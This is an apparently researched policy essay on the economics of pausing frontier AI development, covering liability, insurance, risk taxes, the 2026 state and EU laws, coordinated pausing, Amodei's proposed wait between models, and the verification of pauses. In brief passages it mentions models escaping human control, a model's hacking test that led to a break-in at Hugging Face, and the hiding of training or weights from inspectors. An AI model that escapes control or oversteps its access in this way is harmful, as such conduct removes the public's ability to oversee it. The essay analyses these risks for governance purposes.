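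The developer also has to expect that it will still exist, and that a court will still be able to collect, when the case ends. If a $49 billion award takes five years to arrive and investors want 10% a year, the developer counts it as only about $30 billion today. With 1,000 warning shots, its threshold would then rise from 0.1% to 0.16%. Weil accepts that if AI systems began to improve very quickly, early cases would not get through the courts in time to change anyone's expectations. A legislature could help by announcing the rule in advance, which courts cannot do. Weil also accepts that the scheme would work poorly if the people running AI companies expected few warning shots.

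Other scholars give lawsuits a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung describe tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. That is a good reason to want liability, but the conditions above suggest that it works much better for frequent, traceable harms than for sudden ones.

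### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance before training or deploying advanced systems, with more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. Insurance turns a loss that may come later into a premium due now. If a developer must hold $100 billion of cover while it trains a model, and an insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 2%, the premium would be at least $2 billion. A pause would save that money, so the threshold falls to 4.8%, as it does with the $2 billion charge for carrying on.

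The premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the danger, so a developer whose leaders thought the risk was negligible would still pay for a 2% chance if the insurer put it at 2%. Weil values insurance partly because it brings a more cautious decision-maker into the process.

An insurer that will pay out at most $100 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 billion or $1,000 trillion. Insurance also covers part of the developer's own loss, which could make the developer less careful unless the insurer inspects its work and raises the premium when it finds problems. To set the required cover, regulators would have to estimate the greatest harm each system is likely to cause, and Weil says this would take advances in testing.

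Insurers may be unwilling to cover frontier developers. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave harm from generative AI out of a firm's general liability policy. Those policies are for ordinary businesses, and a frontier developer would need cover for much greater risks. Under Weil's proposal, a developer could go ahead with training only after it found an insurer willing to sell it a policy it could afford, so the requirement would work as a ban if no insurer offered one.

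Nuclear power faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a reactor accident might cause. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, American operators must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for a large reactor site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

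If ten AI developers each pledged $50 billion to a similar pool, it would hold $500 billion, or 0.05% of the loss in the example. Each would lose $50 billion if a rival caused such an accident, which might persuade them to check one another's work. But if they all paid equally, the other nine would bear 90% of the payout for one developer's accident, which would weaken that developer's reason to take care. To avoid this, the developer at fault would have to pay first and pay more than the others.

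Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims, and he wants liability to prevent catastrophes. He also says the Act and the strict safety rules that accompanied it almost entirely stifled nuclear energy. But a cap should make reactors cheaper to run, so the safety rules seem the more likely cause.

### Taxing the risk

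A government could also tax a developer in advance for the risk it creates. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to other people. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares such taxes with liability and compulsory testing in a model where the developer is more optimistic than everyone else.

The model has one developer, many households and two periods. Each household can buy a licence for an AI product. Every licence sold does a little harm to everyone, including non-buyers and the developer. Nobody knows at the start how great the harm is. In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm but exposes people to more of it. In the second period, the developer decides whether to sell the product to everyone or withdraw it.

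Suppose there are 99 households and one developer, and the developer charges $100 for a licence, which is all it is worth to the buyer. If each licence harms all 100 of them by more than $1 each, the product does more harm than good. Without regulation, the developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it would sell the product unless that share was more than $100 per licence.

Requiring the developer to compensate the households for any harm that occurs solves the problem if everyone expects the same harm, because the developer then bears all of the harm and collects all of the benefit. But suppose society expects a licence to do $2 of harm to each person, while the developer expects 50 cents. The developer expects a $100 sale to cost it $50, made up of $49.50 in compensation and 50 cents of harm to itself, so it sells. Society expects the same sale to do $200 of harm. The developer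 would have to compensate the households in full, but it still sells because it expects less harm than society does.

If the government instead collects $198 in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm to the households, the developer does not sell. Guerreiro and colleagues find that an advance tax can always lead to the right final release decision, because the government can charge nothing if the product is worth releasing and the whole price if it is not. This amounts to approving or forbidding the sale.

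Advance taxes fail to correct how many people a developer tests on. An optimistic developer expects good news from testing and little harm to the people in the test, so it wants to test on too many people. To set a tax that corrects this exactly, the government would have to know how optimistic the developer is. If asked, the developer would claim to be pessimistic so it would pay less tax. A single rate for all developers would be too high for some and too low for others.

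A limit on the number of people in the test avoids this problem. In the model, every developer is at least as optimistic as society, so each would want to test on at least as many people as society would. Each therefore tests on as many people as the limit allows, and the government doesn't need to know what any of them believes. After the test, the government approves the product or orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this combination gives the best possible outcome in their model.

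An advance tax also partly works when the developer can't pay for all the harm. The model represents this limited liability by capping the tax in any period at the developer's sales. Charging for harm after it happens then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk, because the developer ignores any harm above the cap. An advance tax still gets the final release right but leaves the test too large.

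The same difference in beliefs weakens the $49 billion charge in the running example. Suppose the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.05% and the government puts it at 1%. The developer expects carrying on to cost $49.5 billion, including the charge, which is slightly less than the $50 billion cost of a pause, so it carries on. If the charge instead rose in proportion to the government's estimate of the risk, from $49 billion at 0.1% to $490 billion at 1%, the developer would pause. But the charge would then depend on the accuracy of an estimate that nobody can check against past cases.

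Three of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to a pause. In the model, the developer captures the full value of its product, unlike real innovators, so full liability looks better there than it would be in practice. Withdrawing the product also ends the harm in the model, which would not be true of a system that had escaped human control. Finally, the modelled harm depends on how many people use the product, so the analysis excludes damage that an AI system causes during training, before anyone has bought it.

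The conclusion about testing also depends on what the developer gets to decide. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how far to go beyond existing technology, with more ambitious products carrying more uncertainty. The government could not credibly threaten to reject products that were too ambitious, because once the developer had paid to build one, the government would do better to test it and release it if it proved safe. Developers could therefore build riskier products than they should, and testing with approval was only the second-best policy. The 2025 version leaves out this choice, which is close to the decision whether to train a more capable model at all. The earlier, less favourable result is therefore the better guide to pauses in training.

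### What the new laws charge

By late 2026, the European Union and three American states had enacted laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. The American laws mostly fine developers for failing to make required disclosures or reports, or for breaking their own safety rules.

California's law, SB 53, came first. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement about its safety measures, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework (its published plan for managing catastrophic risk). Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was going through the legislature, and Anthropic supported the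 bill.

An earlier California bill would have fined developers up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run that used $5 billion of computing, the maximum fines would be $500 million and $1.5 billion.

New York reduced its fines too. The legislature first passed the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The governor signed a version with a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and their fees pay for a new state office that enforces the law. AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that further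 amendments in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

Illinois copied much of this in a law signed on 6 July 2026 and added independent audits, which neither of the other states requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template emerging among the three states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a first violation costs up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

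The European Union's fines are much larger. Article 101 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine if the developer breaks its duties under the Act or refuses a request from the Commission.

| Law | Largest fine | Developer's threshold if that fine applied to a refusal to pause |
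|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover ($1.95 billion in the example) | 4.8% |
| California | $1 million per violation | 4.9999% |
| New York | $3 million for repeat violations | 4.9997% |
| Illinois | $3 million for repeat violations | 4.9997% |

None of the American fines would matter to a developer comparing them with a pause that costs $50 billion. Fines in Illinois would add up to $49 billion only after more than 16,000 repeat violations. The European fine has some effect, and it is the closest these laws come to charging developers for not pausing, because it can be imposed on a developer that refuses to withdraw a model. But it does not apply to training new models outside Europe.

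The state laws could still indirectly penalise a developer for failing to pause. If the developer has promised in its framework to stop when its safeguards are inadequate, carrying on breaks the framework and incurs the fine. This gives developers a reason to promise less. In February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but competition is a much more likely explanation than a possible $1 million fine.

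Audits don't directly change the threshold either, because a developer has to pay for them whether or not it pauses, but they do produce useful information. Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have no financial stake in the developer and must see the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The auditor then reports on whether the developer met its legal duties and followed its own plan, and on how well its internal controls work. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. A developer with a weak plan could still pass, because the auditor checks compliance against the developer's own plan.

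The Illinois law does not allow victims to sue for violations, but it leaves their other legal rights alone. An audit that showed a developer ignoring its own plan might help someone prove negligence. Incident reports would probably help less, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The law also limits "catastrophic risk" to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, not counting a fall in a company's share price.

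### Changing who decides

A developer can also change its threshold without paying anyone, by giving the decision to people who count different losses. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. If directors gave up $50 billion to protect the public and shareholders sued, this status would help the directors defend their decision.

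Public benefit corporation status allows directors to pause but doesn't force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make directors balance profit against the public benefit, and those shareholders lose money in a pause. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

Giving a nonprofit or trust power over the board goes further. Trustees who own no shares lose no money in a pause, so on the simple rule they should want one at the slightest risk to their lives. But they can't run the company without investors and staff. When the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute was about whether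 he had been honest with the board, not about a pause, but it showed how hard it is for a board to act against people whose wealth depends on the company.

The record since then is mixed. Anthropic, which has a trust that helps choose its board, weakened its promise to pause but later delayed a model even though, by its own account, no incident forced it to. OpenAI paused mainly after incidents that would have alarmed any company. Both companies have unusual structures, so comparing them shows little about what an ordinary company would have done.

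The law could also make executives personally responsible. A penalty after a catastrophe would have little effect on them, since the catastrophe would take their wealth and perhaps their lives anyway. A fine for continuing when a pause was due could work, and for most managers it could be small. For the employee in the earlier example, a fine of $78,000 would lower the threshold for pausing from 0.45% to society's 0.1%. For the founder with $20 billion of shares, the fine would have to be about $980 million.

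Prison may be the only penalty that deters both billionaire executives and less wealthy ones, because both lose the same amount of time for the same sentence. For fines to deter executives, lawmakers would also have to stop companies from reimbursing or insuring them. A court could punish an executive for continuing development only if a law or an official had already made clear when the company had to stop.

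## What would make pausing cheaper, or take the decision out of a developer's hands?

If all the developers in the running example paused together, none would lose its $40 billion of business to rivals, so the cost of a pause would fall to $10 billion and the threshold from 5% to 1%. No fine in current law would have nearly as large an effect. But 1% is still ten times the social threshold. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.5%, developers who were free to coordinate would agree to carry on, and only someone outside the industry could stop them.

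Coordination also loses much of its value if one company stays out. If the outsider wins a quarter of the $40 billion and accounts for a quarter of the risk, the pause costs the developer $20 billion and removes three-quarters of the risk. The developer's threshold is then $20 billion divided by $750 billion, or 2.7%.

### A scheme for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out a detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

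1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. A developer whose model fails a set of tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

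A failed test triggers the pause, so the companies have to agree on the tests but not on the probability of a catastrophe. Agreeing on the tests is easier before anyone knows whose model will fail. The third step keeps a developer that pauses from losing business to rivals. Without it, the developer that tested most thoroughly would stop most often, and its competitors would profit from those pauses.

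Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. The loosest is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In another, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In a stricter version, one auditor tests every developer's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Under the looser versions, a company that is behind might be glad to fail its own test, because its failure would also stop the leader. The leader might then dispute the result. A single outside auditor that chose and ran the tests would leave both companies with little influence over the outcome. But only the legal version deals with a company that refuses to take part, and only it could make developers pause below their joint threshold of 1%.

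### Why competitors can't simply agree

Alaga and Schuett think the scheme is promising but name antitrust law as a major obstacle. Competitors that agree to stop improving their products avoid losing customers to one another, but their customers miss out on better products. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Executives who break it can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

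Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unsafe. The argument for a coordinated pause rests on a very similar idea. Courts might be more lenient towards a shared testing standard than towards a promise to stop training, since companies that pass the tests remain free to compete.

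Companies can lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because antitrust law protects petitions to the government. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The federal government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Every option except lobbying needs a willing administration, and President Trump opposes slowing AI down.

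In September, Amodei still described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support, which suggests that no exemption covered them. The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI nevertheless urged developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordinated slowing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law if it orders what they do and actively supervises it, but a letter from lawmakers does neither.

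### What the signatories promised

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

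The signatories wanted the tools to exist in case slowing down ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not promise to slow down, and their signatures bind neither them nor their employers. Still, the request is what we would expect from people in a prisoner's dilemma, who would not stop alone but would rather that everyone stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in those terms and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

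The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, carries more weight. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint an overseer. He called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An overseer with no legal powers can embarrass a company but can't fine it or halt its work. The nearest thing to enforcement may be a shareholder lawsuit against a company that falsely claimed to comply.

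These commitments are also not a promise to stop. Controls and audits cost a company the same whether or not it pauses, so they don't change its threshold for pausing. The Accord's main value for a pause is probably that it brought most of the American companies whose participation would matter into one arrangement.

### A compulsory wait between one model and the next

On 30 November, Amodei called for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and again before releasing it, and they would have to report serious incidents. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes the proposal in detail.

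The most unusual element is the speed limit. A company that trained a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next generation. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a small trial of the same idea. Amodei compares the measure to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

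Waiting to use a new model for AI research delays its successor more the faster AI improves itself. Suppose that building the successor takes 180 days with the old model's help and 120 days with the new model's. During a 90-day wait, researchers complete half of the work with the old model. The new model then helps them finish the other half in 60 days, so the successor takes 150 days instead of 120. If the new model could do all of the work in 10 days, the same wait would mean the successor took 95 days instead of 10.

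| Length of wait | Successor takes (new model could do the work in 120 days) | Successor takes (new model could do the work in 10 days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 10 days |
| 14 days | 125 days | 23 days |
| 60 days | 140 days | 67 days |
| 90 days | 150 days | 95 days |

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The wait is a small burden while people do most of the research and a large one once AI does most of it. Nobody has to estimate the chance of catastrophe each time, and no official has to take the blame for ordering a halt. American rivals would face the same wait, so a developer would lose less business by obeying.

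A foreign rival might not wait, and Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the table's slower case, a 90-day wait cuts the pace of progress by a fifth, so China would close a six-month gap in about two and a half years if it kept the old pace. In the faster case, a rival without the rule could build nine successors in the time an American company took to build one. Unless China had a similar rule, the American one would therefore be hardest to keep when progress was fastest, which is when it would be most needed.

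Amodei would combine the rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that domestic pacing would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable. This seems right for companies that copy, but domestic pacing would do little to slow a rival that could improve its own models without help.

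The wait also has loopholes. Someone has to define "much more capable", and a company might avoid meeting the definition by training a series of smaller improvements. Safety research can improve capabilities too, so someone would have to enforce the limits of the exemption. A company could also use the new model for everything else during the wait, including tests of its hacking ability like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

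### When could a regulator stop a model?

Under Amodei's principles, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities could block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the model posed an unacceptable risk to society or passed a capability threshold without matching safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests no figures for the thresholds, leaving them to a qualified agency.

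Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had asked for much less. On 19 October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that Politico had obtained a confidential draft bill written by the company. The American law firm Baker Botts describes the bill's terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay.

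| Proposal | What the decider could stop | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Release or use | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Amodei's principles, November | Release, training or internal use | Unacceptable risk, or capability that outruns safety | A government authority |
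| OpenAI's statement, November | Not specified | Capability that outruns safeguards | Not specified |

Any global catastrophe would meet the draft's $1 billion test, which is a millionth of the loss in the running example. The "foreseeable, near-term" test is harder to meet, and it gives no probability. If a judge required the disaster to be more likely than not, the threshold for halting a model would be 50%, which is 500 times the social threshold and ten times the developer's own. If the judge accepted a 1% chance as foreseeable, the government could act well before the developer would. A danger expected to emerge only two models later might not count as near-term.

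The draft and the essay also conflict over state laws. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Democrats won both chambers of Congress after the draft and before the essay, which may explain part of the change. A draft meant to attract votes from both parties is also likely to contain weaker requirements than an essay. Anthropic would have to publish a revised bill to show which version it would lobby for.

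In OpenAI's statement, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, but they name no regulator. The limit would rise as confidence in safety grew, and companies would have to show suitable safeguards before their models passed each capability threshold. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, notes that the plan is less specific than Amodei's and does not mention government intervention. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind and losing business to rivals. But without someone to enforce the standards, a company could still win that business by ignoring them.

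Regulators would have their own thresholds for pausing, which would depend on the blame they expect. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official might, for example, block the model of a company that had criticised the president.

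Amodei seems to have worried about this too. In June he proposed limiting the power to four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). The federal judge in the October draft serves a similar purpose. But each extra condition or hearing makes it slower and harder to stop a dangerous model as well as a harmless one.

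Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a bill in Congress under which independent verifiers would review developers' safety plans. A congressional aide said the final version would force companies to do whatever the verifiers considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. A ban would remove the need to estimate each new AI model's risk, but in Jones's model, the risk must be much higher to justify giving up AI forever than to justify a one-year pause.

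Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the new Congress could pass a law but the White House might resist it.

### Do the rules suit the companies that propose them?

Le Pogam also charges that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers, which economists call regulatory capture. The charge applies less to the Anthropic framework behind the draft bill, because a company falls under the framework only if it develops very large models and also passes one of two financial limits: $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending. A start-up below those limits would have no obligations under it. The burden would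 be heaviest for a company that had just passed the revenue limit, since $20 million in compliance costs would take 4% of $500 million in revenue but only 0.03% of $65 billion.

Luis Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, made a sharper criticism after Anthropic called in June for a way to slow or pause AI. He said the main threat to the profits of frontier companies was open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the companies frightened people enough, governments would forbid such models and allow only "trusted developers", as quoted in *What's Happening Now*. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. But a power to block models with weak safeguards would probably affect open models most, whatever its purpose, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the files.

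We can't judge a company's motive from the request alone. A company that sincerely wants to pause and one that wants to slow down a rival would ask for the same law, because both would gain if the rival had to stop too. For example, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its own next model. A law that bound both companies would help Anthropic even if the danger were imaginary.

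The provisions that work most against a proposer's interests are better evidence of its motives. Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the new rules. He would also leave most state laws in place, and neither position protects an incumbent. A 60-to-90-day wait would also hurt the company with the best model most. But the October draft's override of state laws suggests self-interest. Some safety experts and progressive lawmakers also object that the November plan is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances, which would be consistent with a company protecting its own freedom to build.

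### Checking that a pause is real

Each developer needs to know that the others have stopped, or it will lose business to a rival that only claims to have paused. Fudenberg and Koh showed that pacing becomes harder to sustain the longer companies can hide new capabilities. Amodei's main remedy is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods and finished models.

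He takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. A bank can't send its supervisors away, and they can order it to change its behaviour. By contrast, the evaluators now working inside AI companies are there by invitation, and the companies can withhold what they consider secret. Amodei's law would make access compulsory for all frontier developers. Evaluators would then be much more useful for a joint pause, especially if they could tell competitors promptly whether a company had passed an agreed limit. They could do this without revealing how the model works, and using a third party would reduce the antitrust risk of rivals sharing sensitive information.

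Paperwork requirements are easier for developers to satisfy without changing what they do. thezvi worries that xAI or Meta could produce a compliant risk report that revealed little. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept its own separate one.

An agreed limit also needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI also took its figures from its private code, so outsiders can't check them. Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by giving every company's model the same secret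 text, but they would still have to test reasoning and hacking ability separately.

Computing power is easier to observe than capability, because large training centres are hard to hide and an inspector could count their chips without reading any code. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips, so a fixed cap on computing power would gradually allow more capable models. That is a reason to prefer Amodei's capability thresholds, though computing records could still help show whether a company was training in secret.

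### What states would need to check

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic's June proposal used treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show it had complied. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspectors from each country watched the gates of a missile factory in the other.

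AI is harder to inspect, because the chips that train a new model can also serve customers or run scientific simulations. An inspector at the gate of a data centre would see the same building either way. An agreement would therefore have to verify several things:

- where the large clusters of advanced chips are, including rented ones;
- whether those clusters are training a model or only running existing ones;
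- how capable the resulting models are;
- whether anyone has copied the weights to an undeclared site.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method for checking what AI chips are being used for. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could repeat short parts of it to see whether it produced the snapshot. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could assemble a large hidden cluster. The method would require chips or software that support inspection, and each country would fear that inspections were a cover for stealing its technology.

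The US–China dialogue has not reached this stage. The missile treaty also shows that trust may not last, since the United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The parties to an AI agreement would have less time to detect a violation because a hidden model, unlike a hidden missile, might be used to build a better one.

### Sharing the prize

Developers might also race less if the winner kept less of the profit, but an ordinary profit tax would not change their thresholds. If a government took 20% of every developer's profits, the developer's shareholders would lose $40 billion in a pause instead of $50 billion, and $800 billion in a catastrophe instead of $1 trillion, so the threshold would still be 5%.

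*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing until its yearly profit passes 0.1% of world output, or about $120 billion today. The rate rises in steps to 50% of any profit above 10% of world output. Signing costs a company almost nothing while such profits are remote, and the clause takes more from the profits of winning the AI race than from those of ordinary business.

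The clause would probably have a modest effect on the threshold. Suppose that $20 billion of the developer's pause cost, and $200 billion of its $1 trillion value, come from the chance of enormous future profits, and that the clause takes half of both. The developer would then lose $40 billion in a pause and $900 billion in a catastrophe, so its threshold would be 4.4%.

Who receives the money matters more. In Tan's example, a winner that gave half of its prize of 3 to charity would keep 1.5, still above the 1.25 at which a player that fears being beaten goes first. Giving 40% to the loser instead would make both players wait. Rivals could get a similar effect by owning shares in one another. If the developer in the example recovered half of its lost business through such shares, its pause would cost $30 billion and its threshold would be 3%. Large holdings between competitors would raise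 antitrust problems.

A company that promises to share its profits may drop the promise once it has profits to share. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. A law or a public shareholding would be harder to undo than a company's own rule. The federal government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, taken in 2025, is an American precedent for such a holding, though outside frontier AI.

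A public stake would change citizens' thresholds as well as developers'. If the American public owned 10% of an AI industry worth $5 trillion, an equal share for each of 340 million people would be worth about $1,500. The industry would have to become about 27 times as valuable for that share to replace the $40,000 that the worker in the earlier example would lose with their job. A larger stake, or one that paid more to people who lost work, could insure the worker fully. That would raise the worker's threshold from 0.004% to 0.02%, closer to society's 0.1%. People with a secure share of the gains would have less reason to support a pause to protect their jobs, and would be more likely to judge it by the danger.
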